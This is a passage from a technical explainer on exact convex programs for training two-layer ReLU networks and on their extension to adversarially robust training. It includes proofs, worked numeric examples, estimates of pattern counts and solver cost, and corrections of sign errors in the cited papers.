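with equality when ‖u‖ = |α|. The right-hand side is the length of v or w, so an optimal network pays exactly β‖v‖ or β‖w‖ for each neuron.

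In the one-neuron example from the first section, the weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) both become the zero vector in the new variables, so the objective can no longer rise between them.

Because the norms are not squared, the penalty tends to set whole vectors to exactly zero. Statisticians use the same penalty in the group lasso, a regression method that selects a few groups of features and discards the rest. Here each group belongs to one pattern, and the vectors for most patterns are usually zero in the solution.

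### Why the optimal values are equal

Let m* be the number of nonzero vectors among the v_i and w_i in an optimal solution. Pilanci and Ergen proved that the convex program and the training problem have the same optimal value if the network has at least m* neurons. One can show this by converting solutions of each problem into solutions of the other.

1. **From a network to the program.** Group the neurons by activation pattern and by the sign of α. For each pattern, let v_i be the sum of αu over its neurons with positive α, and let w_i be the sum of |α|u over those with negative α. The scores stay the same, and the sums satisfy the constraints because each cone is closed under addition. The penalty cannot rise, because the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths.
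2. **From the program to a network.** Turn each nonzero v_i into a neuron with u = v_i/√‖v_i‖ and α = √‖v_i‖. Turn each nonzero w_i into a neuron with u = w_i/√‖w_i‖ and α = −√‖w_i‖. The constraints ensure that each neuron has the pattern D_i, so the scores stay the same. For a vector v_i, both ‖u‖² and α² equal ‖v_i‖, so the penalty is β‖v_i‖, as in the program.

By step 1, the program's optimum is a lower bound on the training objective of a network of any width. Together with step 2, this means the optimum equals the minimum training objective when the network has at least m* neurons.

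The program can have several optimal solutions, and the one with the fewest nonzero vectors has at most n + 1. Each neuron contributes n scores and a penalty, which form a list of n + 1 numbers. If more than n + 1 neurons are active, their lists are linearly dependent, so we can scale some neurons up and others down, keeping the total scores and penalty the same, until one reaches zero. A network with n + 1 neurons is therefore always wide enough, although a solver may return a solution that uses more.

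The width condition is needed because narrow networks can be harder to train optimally than wide ones. *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (Kim and Pilanci, 2024) cites a proof that training a single ReLU neuron is NP-hard.

Pilanci and Ergen's own proof uses duality, which also provides a way to certify that a network is optimal. Take L to be half the sum of the squared errors, and let z be any list of n numbers such that |z·max(0, Xu)| ≤ β for every u of length at most 1. Then every network, whatever its width, has a training objective of at least

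z·y − ½‖z‖².

The bound follows from adding two inequalities. For any scores f, the loss ½‖y − f‖² is at least z·(y − f) − ½‖z‖². The condition on z ensures that z·f is at most β Σ_j |α_j|·‖u_j‖, which is at most the penalty.

The condition on z must hold for infinitely many vectors u, but z·max(0, Xu) is linear in u within each pattern. Pilanci and Ergen therefore replaced the condition with finitely many convex ones, and the dual of the resulting problem is the convex program.

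Wang and Lacotte (2020), in *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, proved the equivalence without duality and described all optimal networks. They also gave what they describe as a polynomial-time test of whether a given network is optimal. The polynomial running time probably assumes data of fixed rank, since checking the condition on z can require checking every pattern.

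### Two points in one dimension

Suppose the training points are x_1 = 1 with label +1 and x_2 = −2 with label −1, with squared loss and β = 0.4. The average loss is half the sum of the two squared errors.

Without a bias, each neuron has a single weight u. The neuron is active only on x_1 if u is positive and only on x_2 if u is negative. A zero weight contributes nothing, so we can ignore it.

| Pattern | Diagonal of D_i | Scores D_i X v_i | Constraint |
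|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (u > 0) | (1, 0) | (v_1, 0) | v_1 ≥ 0 |
| 2 (u < 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −2v_2) | v_2 ≤ 0 |

The same constraints apply to w_1 and w_2, so the program is to minimise

½(v_1 − w_1 − 1)² + ½(−2v_2 + 2w_2 + 1)² + 0.4(|v_1| + |w_1| + |v_2| + |w_2|).

The first point needs a positive score, and only v_1 can make it positive, so w_1 = 0. The remaining terms, ½(v_1 − 1)² + 0.4v_1, are smallest at v_1 = 0.6, where they equal 0.32. The second point needs a negative score, so v_2 = 0. The remaining terms, ½(2w_2 + 1)² + 0.4|w_2|, are smallest at w_2 = −0.4, where they equal 0.18. The optimal value is 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.5.

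The recovery formulas give u_1 = α_1 = √0.6, or about 0.775, and u_2 = α_2 = −√0.4, or about −0.632. The network is therefore

f(x) = 0.6 max(0, x) − 0.4 max(0, −x).

Its scores are 0.6 at x = 1 and −0.8 at x = −2, so its loss is ½(0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.1. The original squared penalty is 0.2 × (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4, and the total is again 0.5.

To prove that this solution is optimal, let z be the list of errors, y − f = (0.4, −0.2). For u = 1, max(0, Xu) is (1, 0), and for u = −1 it is (0, 2). Both give |z·max(0, Xu)| = 0.4 = β, so z meets the condition. The lower bound is z·y − ½‖z‖² = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so no network of any width can have an objective below 0.5.

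The solution has two nonzero vectors, so m* = 2. With a single neuron, the best possible value is 0.68, reached by fitting x_2 and giving x_1 a score of zero. Gradient descent may not reach even that value. If u and α both start positive and the steps are small, the neuron never activates on x_2, and training ends at 0.82.

Gradient descent can also get stuck in networks that are wide enough for the theorem to hold. Pilanci and Ergen trained networks on five points, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with labels +1, −1, +1, +1 and −1. They used stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a few points at a time, from ten random starts. With eight neurons, more than the n + 1 = 6 that the theorem requires, runs got stuck at local minima. More runs reached the optimum as the width increased to 15 and then 50. Solving the convex program gives the optimum from any starting point.

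### How many patterns are there?

Each training point x_k divides the space of weight vectors u into a half where x_k·u is positive and a half where it is negative. With two features, the borders for n training points are n lines through the origin. If no two lines coincide, they cut the plane into 2n sectors, each with its own sign pattern, so 40 points give 80 patterns.

In general, the count depends on the rank r of X, which is the number of linearly independent columns. The rank is at most the number of features, d, and often equals it. Pilanci and Ergen use the bounds

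P ≤ 2[C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, r − 1)] ≤ 2r(e(n − 1)/r)^r,

where e ≈ 2.718. The sum is exact when the points are in general position, meaning that they have no special alignment. The simpler expression on the right is convenient for describing growth but can be far too high. For n = 40 and r = 2, it gives 11,239, about 140 times the true maximum of 80.

| Rank r, with n = 40 | Patterns in general position | Simpler bound |
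|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 11,239 |
| 5 | 184,342 | 43 million |
| 10 | 586 million | 360 billion |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion (2^40) | 7 × 10^18 |

The program has 2dP unknowns and 2nP inequalities. For 40 points with two features, that is 320 unknowns and 6,400 inequalities, which is a small problem for a computer. For CIFAR-10, if the 50,000 by 3,072 data matrix has full rank and the images are in general position, there are more than 10^5,000 patterns, so the program is too large to write down.

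With the squared loss, a standard solver takes on the order of d³r³(n/r)^(3r) steps. For a fixed rank r, this is polynomial in the number of training points n, but the number of steps is exponential in the rank, and the exponent of n rises from 6 at r = 2 to 30 at r = 10. Even so, the convex program was a large improvement on the best exact method that Pilanci and Ergen knew of, which takes on the order of 2^m·n^(dm) steps for m neurons and d features. With two features and 50 neurons, the number of steps in that method grows as n^100.

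Pilanci and Ergen argue that the exponential dependence cannot be avoided unless P = NP, citing a hardness proof for networks with two neurons. That proof does not directly cover the wide networks in their theorem, but Kim and Pilanci cite later work relating two-layer network training to Max-Cut, which suggests that wide networks are also hard to train exactly.

### What later work can solve exactly

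Later convex reformulations cover more kinds of network, but none of those described below makes exact training polynomial-time for general data of high rank.

Convolutional networks limit the rank, but the convex program is still far too large to solve, even though the time required is polynomial. Each neuron takes only a small patch of an image as input. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels has nine weights, so the rank is at most 9 however large the image is. But every patch counts as a separate row of data, and a single greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels has 900 patches, which allow up to about 2 × 10^19 patterns at rank 9. Pilanci and Ergen extended their program to some two-layer convolutional networks, and *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures* (2020) gives a program for three-layer ones, which needs patterns for both hidden layers.

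Restricting the weights helps more. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) points out that there are far fewer patterns if most weights are zero. Suppose the data have 40 points and 20 features, and each neuron may use only two features. Each of the 190 pairs of features gives at most 80 patterns, so there are at most 15,200 patterns in total, compared with up to 550 billion without the restriction. The solution is then optimal only among networks that obey the restriction.

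Another line of work avoids listing patterns. In 2020, *Vector-output ReLU Neural Network Problems are Copositive Programs* connected the training of networks with several outputs to completely positive matrices, which are sums of products zzᵀ where every vector z has only nonnegative entries. Prakhya, Birdal and Yurtsever (2024), in *Convex Formulations for Training Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, used such matrices to write an exact convex program whose size does not depend on the number of patterns. For 40 points with two features and one output, the unknown is a single matrix with 83 rows. In this case, their equivalence theorem requires at least 3,239 neurons, whereas 41 are always enough for Pilanci and Ergen's.

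This program is convex but still NP-hard to solve. The completely positive matrices form a convex set, but no efficient method is known for deciding whether a matrix belongs to it. Prakhya and colleagues therefore replaced the set with a larger one that semidefinite programming can handle in polynomial time. The relaxed program gives a lower bound on the training optimum, and a rounding step is needed to turn its solution into a network.

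*Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (2025) describes a completely positive program for ReLU networks of any depth, and states that the program does not make exact training possible in polynomial time. Prakhya and Yurtsever (2026), in *Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting*, did the same for deep networks without ReLUs. Reduced-rank regression, a classical method, could already train those networks to the optimum easily, and Prakhya and Yurtsever present their program as a contribution to theory.

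The usual way to make Pilanci and Ergen's program practical is to include only a random sample of the patterns. Leaving out patterns removes options, so the smaller program's optimum is never below the full program's. Kim and Pilanci proved that, with high probability, the smaller program's optimum is at most C·√(log 2n) times as high, where n is the number of data points and C is an unspecified constant. For 300 points, √(log 2n) is about 2.5. Their theorem assumes normally distributed data, a fixed ratio of points to features, and a large number of features. For 1,000 points with 1,000 features and a failure parameter of 0.01, it requires at least about 7,400 sampled patterns, a tiny fraction of the 2^1,000 possible ones. In an experiment with 300 points and 10 features, about 30 neurons were enough to reach a low value.

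Sampling can also give the exact optimum, but only if the sample includes the right patterns. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) states that the sampled program has the same solution under "mild conditions" and uses the sampled program for that reason. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, show that the sample must contain every pattern that some optimal network uses. This is much harder to guarantee than "mild" suggests, because nobody knows those patterns in advance and the only way to be sure of including them is to list all possible patterns.

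Yin and Lesage-Landry instead take the patterns from a trained network. Solving the convex program with those patterns and the same output-weight signs gives the best network that shares both, so the result is never worse than the starting network. Earlier versions of this idea allowed both signs for every pattern, which could double the number of neurons and made it unclear whether an improvement came from better optimisation or from the larger network.

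All these programs need a convex loss, so they cannot directly minimise the number of mistakes. *Deep-ICE* (He, Miao and Little, 2025) gives an exact algorithm for that problem, which also works for narrow networks. With N points, D features and K neurons, it takes on the order of N^(DK+1) steps in the worst case. For 40 points, two features and three neurons, that is 40^7, or about 160 billion. *Deep-ICE* reports exact solutions only for small data sets.

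## How does a convex program bound the whole min-max problem?

Pilanci and Ergen's convex program fits a network to fixed inputs. Bai and colleagues extended it to the min-max problem by replacing the loss in the objective with its maximum over the perturbation boxes and tightening the constraints so that no perturbation in a box can switch a neuron on or off. The program is still convex, and its optimal value is never below the min-max optimum. For common losses, the maximum has a closed form, so training does not need an attack.

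### Why a maximum in the objective is not enough

In the program for ordinary training, the score of training point k is Σ_i d_ik x_k·(v_i − w_i). Here d_ik is the kth diagonal entry of D_i, which is 1 if pattern i has the neuron on at x_k and 0 if it has the neuron off. The obvious way to add an attacker is to replace x_k with x_k + δ_k and maximise the loss over the box:

max_{‖δ_k‖∞ ≤ ε} ℓ(Σ_i d_ik (x_k + δ_k)·(v_i − w_i), y_k).

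This fails because d_ik stays fixed while the input moves. If a perturbation flips a neuron, the formula no longer equals the network's output.

Consider a training point x = −0.2 with label −1, ε = 0.5 and the network f(x) = 10 max(0, x) − 1, where the −1 comes from a feature fixed at 1. The neuron max(0, x) is off at −0.2, so its entry in the pattern is 0. The formula then gives a score of −1 for every perturbation, so the largest hinge loss under it is 0. But the perturbed input can range from −0.7 to 0.3, and the neuron switches on once x is positive. At x = 0.3 the score is 2, so the network misclassifies the input with a hinge loss of 3.

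Training on this formula would do nothing to prevent such networks. A neuron that is off at a training point adds nothing to the formula there, however steeply its output rises nearby. The formula can also err in the other direction. When a perturbation switches off a neuron that was on, the neuron's output in the formula can fall below zero, while its real output stays at zero.

Maximising only over the perturbations that leave every neuron in its original state, where the formula is correct, can also miss the worst perturbation. In the example, these perturbations give the inputs from −0.7 to 0, where the loss is 0, so the maximum misses the loss of 3. Bai and colleagues consider versions of this idea in their proof and reject them for this reason.

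### The robust constraints

The solution is to restrict the weights instead of the perturbations. Bai and colleagues allow a vector v_i only if its neuron keeps the pattern D_i over the whole box of every training point:

(2D_i − I)(X + Δ)v_i ≥ 0 for every Δ with entries between −ε and ε.

Row k of Δ is the perturbation of point k. The same condition applies to w_i. These robust constraints contain infinitely many inequalities, but one inequality per training point has the same effect. To derive it for point k, let e = 2d_ik − 1, which is +1 if the neuron should be on and −1 if it should be off.

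1. The condition for this point is e(x_k + δ)·v_i ≥ 0 for every δ in the box. It holds for all of them if it holds for the δ that makes the left side smallest.
2. The left side equals e x_k·v_i + e δ·v_i, and only the second term depends on δ. Each feature contributes to it separately, so the smallest value comes from moving every feature by ε against the sign of its coefficient: δ = −ε · e · sign(v_i).
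3. At this δ, the second term is −ε‖v_i‖₁, because e² = 1.
4. The neuron therefore keeps its state over the whole box exactly when e x_k·v_i ≥ ε‖v_i‖₁.

Collecting the n inequalities for each vector gives

(2D_i − I)Xv_i ≥ ε‖v_i‖₁ and (2D_i − I)Xw_i ≥ ε‖w_i‖₁.

In each constraint, every entry on the left must be at least as large as the single number on the right. When ε = 0, these are the constraints of the original program.

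The proofs by Bai and colleagues omit a minus sign. They give the minimiser in step 2 as +ε · e · sign(v_i), which is the perturbation that maximises the left side. Their final constraint is still correct.

The constraint keeps each neuron's border, where its input is zero, at least ε away from every training point in l-infinity distance. For neuron i and training point x_k, this distance is |x_k·v_i| / ‖v_i‖₁, the smallest change per feature that moves x_k to the border. Verifiers use the same test to find neurons that they don't need to split into two cases. Here, training makes every neuron pass the test at every training point.

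For a case with two features p and q, take v = (1, 1) and w = (−1, 1). The corresponding network is

f(p, q) = max(0, p + q) − max(0, q − p).

Let the training points be A = (2, 1) with label +1 and B = (−1, 2) with label −1. The first neuron has an input of 3 at A and 1 at B, so it is on at both points. The second has an input of −1 at A, where it is off, and 3 at B, where it is on. Both neurons' weight vectors have an l1 norm of 2, so with ε = 0.4 the constraints require every neuron's input to be at least 0.8 away from zero. All four inputs meet this requirement.

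With ε = 0.6 the required distance is 1.2, and two of the inputs don't meet it. For the second neuron at A, the formula in step 2 gives the perturbation (−0.6, 0.6), which moves A to (1.4, 1.6). The neuron's input there is 0.2, so the neuron switches on. The largest radius the constraints allow for this network is 0.5.

If the network has biases, the data matrix contains a column of ones that the attacker cannot change, so the l1 norms should leave out the bias weight. Including it still gives a valid upper bound, but possibly a looser one, because the program would defend against an attacker who can also shift the biases.

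### The robust convex program

With the maximum in the objective and the robust constraints in place, the program is:

minimise max_Δ L(Σ_i D_i(X + Δ)(v_i − w_i)) + β Σ_i (‖v_i‖ + ‖w_i‖)

subject to (2D_i − I)Xv_i ≥ ε‖v_i‖₁ and (2D_i − I)Xw_i ≥ ε‖w_i‖₁ for every pattern D_i in the list.

The maximum is over all Δ with entries between −ε and ε. As before, L is the average loss over the training points and must be convex in the scores.

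The objective is convex even though it contains a maximisation. For any fixed Δ, the scores are linear in the unknown vectors, so the loss is convex in them, and the maximum of convex functions is convex. The constraints are also convex, because each requires ε‖v_i‖₁, a convex function of v_i, to be at most a linear function of v_i. Any local minimum of the program is therefore global.

The program always has a solution, since setting every vector to zero satisfies all the constraints. Bai and colleagues include every pattern that some weight vector can produce on some perturbed version of the data. The upper bound still holds for any subset of these patterns, because leaving out a pattern only removes options from the minimisation.

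### Proof of the upper bound

Bai and colleagues prove that the optimal value of the convex program is an upper bound on the optimum of the min-max problem, provided the network has at least as many neurons as the program's solution has nonzero vectors. The proof converts a solution of the program into a network and shows that the two objectives have the same value.

1. **Build the network.** Take any vectors that satisfy the robust constraints. Turn each nonzero v_i and w_i into a neuron with the same recovery formulas as in ordinary convex training. If the network has neurons left over, give them zero weights.
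2. **Compare one neuron's output.** The formulas make u a positive multiple of v_i, with αu = v_i, so the neuron switches at the same border. If d_ik = 1, the constraints guarantee that (x_k + δ)·u is at least 0 for every δ in the box, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. If d_ik = 0, it is at most 0 and the output is 0. In both cases the neuron adds d_ik (x_k + δ)·v_i to the score. The same argument for w_i gives −d_ik (x_k + δ)·w_i.
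3. **Compare the losses.** Adding up the neurons, the network's score at x_k + δ equals the program's formula for every δ in the box. The two losses are therefore the same function of the perturbation and have the same maximum. A perturbation that is worst for the formula is also worst for the network.
4. **Compare the penalties.** As in ordinary convex training, the neuron built from v_i has a penalty of β‖v_i‖, which is its term in the program.
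5. **Conclude.** The program's objective equals the min-max objective of this particular network. The min-max optimum is the lowest objective that any network of that width can have, so it cannot be higher.

Steps 1 to 4 apply to every set of vectors that satisfies the constraints. If a solver stops early at such a set, its current value is still an upper bound on the min-max optimum and is also the exact min-max objective of the network those vectors define. Neither property is guaranteed if the solution slightly violates the constraints, because some neuron might then flip near the edge of a box.

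The width condition is easy to meet when the list of patterns is short. A program with 36 patterns has 72 vectors, so a network with 72 neurons is wide enough. For a complete list, the argument that limited ordinary convex training to n + 1 neurons needs a small change. The network must now keep its slope in each of the d features at all n training points, as well as its total penalty. These are nd + 1 numbers, so some optimal solution has at most nd + 1 nonzero vectors.

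Bai, Gautam and colleagues checked the equality in step 3 numerically in *Practical Convex Formulations of One-hidden-layer Neural Network Adversarial Training*, the conference version of their work. They trained a network on 34 random points in two dimensions with ε = 0.08, chose one of the points at random and plotted the difference between the formula's loss and the network's loss around it. The difference was zero throughout the box.

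The equality holds only around the training points. Near a new input, a neuron may well switch state, and the program's formula then gives neither the exact worst loss nor a bound on it.

### A restriction on the learner

The interval, linear and semidefinite bounds allow the learner any weights but let the attacker do more than a real one could. The robust convex program limits the attacker to exactly the perturbation box and restricts which networks the learner can choose. Bai and colleagues explain that the inner maximum is exact, and that the whole gap between the program and the min-max problem comes from excluding networks in which a perturbation can switch a neuron on or off.

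In the network with p + q and q − p, the first neuron's output ranges from 0.2 to 1.8 and the second's from 2.2 to 3.8 over the box around B = (−1, 2) with ε = 0.4. Interval arithmetic combines the first neuron's maximum with the second's minimum, so its bound on the score is 1.8 − 2.2 = −0.4. But both neurons stay on throughout the box, where f(p, q) = (p + q) − (q − p) = 2p, so the highest score is 2 × (−0.6) = −1.2. The robust convex program uses −1.2 because it adds the neurons' weights together before maximizing the score over perturbations.

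If the list of patterns is complete, the program's optimum is the lowest min-max objective among networks in which no neuron changes state inside any training box. The proof above shows that every solution of the program corresponds to such a network. Conversely, we can convert any such network into vectors for the program by grouping its neurons and summing within each group, as in ordinary convex training, without raising the objective. The sums still satisfy the robust constraints because the l1 norm of a sum is at most the sum of the l1 norms.

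The bound is therefore exact whenever an optimal network for the min-max problem has no neuron that flips inside a training box. This is always true when ε = 0, and the theorem then reduces to that of Pilanci and Ergen. Even if a better network exists outside the class, the program's solution is still useful because it is an actual network with a known robust loss on the training data.

Yin and Lesage-Landry apply the same kind of step to another robust objective. They penalise the network's Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the score can change with the input, instead of maximising over a box. That training problem is also nonconvex, and they replace it with what they call a convex restriction. In their regression experiments, the restriction reached lower values of the Lipschitz-regularised objective than existing methods. The resulting networks were more accurate and more robust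 on some data sets, though apparently not all.

### The worst loss in closed form

The program still contains a maximum over Δ, which standard solvers for convex problems do not accept directly. The robust constraints make it easy to remove. Define

θ_k = Σ_i d_ik (v_i − w_i).

The vector θ_k is the slope of the network in the box around x_k. The score at x_k + δ is (x_k + δ)·θ_k, which is linear in δ, so the closed form for linear classifiers applies with θ_k in place of w. Over the box, the score takes every value from x_k·θ_k − ε‖θ_k‖₁ to x_k·θ_k + ε‖θ_k‖₁, reaching both extremes at vertices. The network as a whole remains nonlinear because θ_k can differ between training points.

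*Adversarial Training of Two-Layer Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (2024) likewise describes the step as minimising an affine function (a linear function plus a constant) over the set of perturbations. For this step, it requires a condition on the network's width. The step also depends on the robust constraints, because without them the score may not be affine over the box.

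**Hinge loss.** As for a linear classifier, the worst perturbation is δ_k = −ε · y_k · sign(θ_k), and the worst loss is

max(0, 1 − y_k x_k·θ_k + ε‖θ_k‖₁).

If an entry of θ_k is zero, changing that feature doesn't affect the score, so the attacker can set it to +ε or −ε and still be at a vertex. At point B in the two-feature example, θ_k = (1, 1) − (−1, 1) = (2, 0), so changing q there has no effect on the score, although both neurons respond to it.

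The loss is convex in the unknowns because θ_k is linear in them, the l1 norm is convex, and taking the maximum with zero preserves convexity. The full training problem for the hinge loss is therefore

minimise (1/n) Σ_k max(0, 1 − y_k x_k·θ_k + ε‖θ_k‖₁) + β Σ_i (‖v_i‖ + ‖w_i‖)

under the robust constraints. No attacker appears in it any more. Bai and colleagues point to the term ε‖θ_k‖₁ as the reason why adversarial training acts as a regulariser, a device that discourages overfitting. It penalises steep slopes, but unlike the penalty on the weights it applies only at points whose worst margin is below 1. A point with a large enough margin contributes nothing, however steep the network is there.

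**Squared loss.** The attacker again pushes the score further from y_k in the direction in which it already errs. With the factor of ½ that Bai and colleagues use, the worst loss is

½(|x_k·θ_k − y_k| + ε‖θ_k‖₁)².

This is convex because the expression in brackets is convex and never negative, and squaring is an increasing convex function of nonnegative numbers.

Bai and colleagues write the squared-loss program in a form that looks unrelated to this one. They minimise a number a plus the penalty, subject to

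z_k ≥ |x_k·θ_k − y_k| + ε‖θ_k‖₁ for each k, z_{n+1} ≥ |2a − ¼| and ‖z‖ ≤ 2a + ¼.

The last two conditions require only that a be at least half the sum of the squared z_k. Squaring the last condition and using (2a + ¼)² − (2a − ¼)² = 2a gives z_1² + … + z_n² ≤ 2a. The conditions are written this way to make the problem a second-order cone program, which limits the Euclidean length of a vector by a linear function and which standard software can solve.

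**Cross-entropy.** This loss always falls as the margin grows, so the worst perturbation is the same as for the hinge loss. With labels +1 and −1, the worst loss is

log(1 + exp(−y_k x_k·θ_k + ε‖θ_k‖₁)).

It is convex because log(1 + e^t) is convex and increasing in t, and the expression inside the exponential is convex.

Bai and colleagues use labels 1 and 0 instead, and a network whose score counts double in the loss. With their labels, 2y_k − 1 is +1 or −1, and the correct formula is

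log(1 + exp(2[−(2y_k − 1) x_k·θ_k + ε‖θ_k‖₁])).

The printed program omits the minus sign before (2y_k − 1). Minimising it would reward negative scores for points with label 1 and positive scores for points with label 0, so it would train the network to give wrong answers. The mistake occurs where the paper combines the two labels in one formula. The proof's separate formulas for each label have the right signs.

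The same perturbation can affect the three losses differently. Suppose a point has label +1, a score of 1.5 and ε‖θ_k‖₁ = 0.8, so the attacker can move the score anywhere between 0.7 and 2.3.

| Loss | At score 0.7 | At score 1.5 | At score 2.3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Squared, with factor ½ | 0.045 | 0.125 | 0.845 | 0.845 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

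The squared loss is largest at the vertex that makes the classifier more confident in the right answer. This is an odd perturbation to defend against in classification, which is another reason to use the hinge loss or cross-entropy.

Bai and colleagues' remark that the inner maximum remains hard for general losses seems too pessimistic for a network with one output and a loss that sums over the training points. Each point's loss then depends on a single score, which lies in a known interval. A convex loss is largest at one end of that interval, so evaluating it at both ends gives the exact maximum. The maximum would still be hard to compute for a loss that combines several training points in one term, or for a network with several outputs.

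### Why no one has to list the vertices

As with a linear classifier, the closed-form formula gives the worst vertex without a search. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, Bai and colleagues used 600 images reduced to 147 features each, so the formula replaces a search over 2^147 (about 2 × 10^44) vertices per image.

The robust constraints allow a similar reduction in the number of checks. A neuron's input is linear in the perturbation, so checking its state over a box would require one inequality per vertex. For the second neuron at A = (2, 1) with ε = 0.4, the inputs at the four vertices are −1.8, −1, −1 and −0.2, all negative, so the neuron stays off. The l1 formula replaces these four checks with the single check 1 ≥ 0.4 × 2. With 147 features, it replaces 2^147 checks with one.

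Bai and colleagues say that one needs to enumerate only the vertices of the perturbation set, because the worst perturbation always lies at one. They are describing how to generate the list of activation patterns. Computing the objective or the constraints for a given list requires no enumeration.

### Other perturbation sets and networks

As with linear classifiers, changing the limit on the attacker changes only the norm. If the perturbation must have lp norm at most ε, the dual norm replaces the l1 norm in the constraints and the loss. The dual norm measures how much a perturbation with bounded lp norm can change a linear function.

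Bai and colleagues also outline programs for convolutional networks with two or three layers, where the robust constraints must hold for every patch of the image. Some of these networks use max pooling, which keeps only the largest output among the patches. For those, Bai and colleagues add the constraint that the same patch gives the largest output throughout the perturbation set, since the network would otherwise switch to a different linear function.

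The convolutional programs perturb each patch separately. When patches overlap, the attacker can give one pixel different values in different patches, which is impossible in a real image. The inner maximum can then exceed the true one, so the convolutional version would still give an upper bound but may lose the exactness of the fully connected version.

### An example with ε = 0.5

Two training points with one feature and no bias are enough to illustrate the whole method. Let x_1 = 2 with label +1 and x_2 = −1 with label −1. We use the hinge loss with β = 0.1. Setting ε = 0.5 gives the boxes [1.5, 2.5] and [−1.5, −0.5].

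A neuron with a positive weight is on only at x_1, and one with a negative weight is on only at x_2. Neither box contains zero, so perturbations do not create any other patterns for nonzero weights. For the first pattern, the robust constraints on v_1 are

2v_1 ≥ 0.5|v_1| and v_1 ≥ 0.5|v_1|,

which hold for every v_1 ≥ 0. For the second pattern, they are −2v_2 ≥ 0.5|v_2| and −v_2 ≥ 0.5|v_2|, which hold for every v_2 ≤ 0. The same conditions apply to w_1 and w_2. These are the constraints of ordinary convex training, so at this radius the robust constraints exclude nothing.

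The slopes in the two boxes are θ_1 = v_1 − w_1 and θ_2 = v_2 − w_2. The closed form gives a worst loss of max(0, 1 − 2θ_1 + 0.5|θ_1|) at the first point. At the second, y_2x_2 = 1, so the worst loss is max(0, 1 − θ_2 + 0.5|θ_2|). Positive slopes lower both losses. Only v_1 can make θ_1 positive and only w_2, which is negative or zero, can make θ_2 positive, so v_2 and w_1 are zero. Writing a = v_1 and b = −w_2, the program is to minimise

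½ max(0, 1 − 1.5a) + 0.1a + ½ max(0, 1 − 0.5b) + 0.1b

over a, b ≥ 0. Raising a by one unit lowers the first loss term by 0.75 and costs 0.1 in penalty, so it pays to raise a until the loss reaches zero at a = 2/3. Raising b by one unit lowers the other loss term by 0.25 and also costs 0.1, so b rises to 2. The optimal value is 0.1 × (2/3 + 2), or about 0.267.

The nonzero vectors are v_1 = 2/3 and w_2 = −2. The recovery formulas give u_1 = α_1 = √(2/3), or about 0.816, and u_2 = α_2 = −√2, or about −1.414. The network is

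f(x) = ⅔ max(0, x) − 2 max(0, −x),

with a slope of 2/3 for positive x and 2 for negative x. Ordinary convex training on the same data, with ε = 0, gives slopes of 1/2 and 1 and an optimal value of 0.15.

| Input | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, trained with ε = 0.5 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Hinge loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score, trained with ε = 0 | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
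| Hinge loss | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The robust network has a margin of exactly 1 at the worst vertex of each box (−0.5 and 1.5), so its robust loss is zero and its min-max objective equals the penalty. The ordinary network has a margin of exactly 1 at the training points. Its robust loss is the average of 0.5 and 0.25, or 0.375, which brings its min-max objective to 0.525, almost twice that of the robust network.

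The value 0.267 is also the true min-max optimum for any network with at least two neurons. With one feature and no bias, every two-layer network has one slope for positive x and another for negative x, and its penalty is at least β times the sum of the slopes' absolute values. The convex program already gives the best pair of slopes, so no such network can achieve a lower value.

The bound stays exact at every radius below 1. Reaching a margin of 1 throughout the second box requires a slope of 1/(1 − ε), which is 2 at ε = 0.5 and 5 at ε = 0.8. Beyond 0.8, the penalty for this slope exceeds the loss it removes, so the optimal network gives the second point a score of zero and incurs a hinge loss of 1 there. The second box extends past zero only when ε exceeds 1, as at ε = 1.2. A neuron can then flip inside the box, and the robust constraints begin to exclude networks.

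## Which activation patterns must be enumerated, and what does solving cost?

The robust convex program needs a list of activation patterns before a solver can start. Moving the training points can produce patterns that the original data do not have. Bai and colleagues include all of these extra patterns in the exact program, but they are unnecessary because the robust constraints force their vectors to zero. The original data usually still have too many patterns to list, so in practice the program uses a sample.

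### Generating patterns from vertices

The perturbation boxes contain infinitely many perturbed versions of the data, but their vertices are enough to generate every activation pattern. Bai and colleagues justify this claim on the grounds that the worst perturbation always lies at a vertex, which establishes where the loss is largest but not which patterns can occur. The claim does, however, have a direct proof.

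For a fixed weight vector u, the neuron's input takes every value from x_k·u − ε‖u‖₁ to x_k·u + ε‖u‖₁ as the perturbed point moves through the box around x_k. It reaches both ends of this range at vertices of the box.

1. If some perturbation turns the neuron on at x_k, the top of this interval is at least 0, so the vertex at the top also turns it on.
2. If some perturbation turns the neuron off, the bottom of the interval is below 0, so the vertex at the bottom also turns it off.
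3. Each point moves independently of the others, so we can choose for each one the vertex that gives the state we want. Every pattern of the perturbed data therefore occurs at some combination of vertices.

For example, suppose three training points have a single feature, with values 1, 2 and 4, and neurons have a bias that the attacker cannot change. Each neuron is then active on one side of a threshold and inactive on the other, so no neuron can be active at 1 and 4 but inactive at 2. With ε = 0.6, the attacker can move the first point to 1.6 and the second to 1.4. A neuron that is active above 1.5 is then active on the first and third points but inactive on the second, a pattern that was impossible on the original data.

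The argument makes the search finite, but it is still impractical because n points with d features have 2^(nd) combinations of vertices. For 34 points in two dimensions, that is about 3 × 10^20.

### Patterns that appear only after perturbation get zero weight

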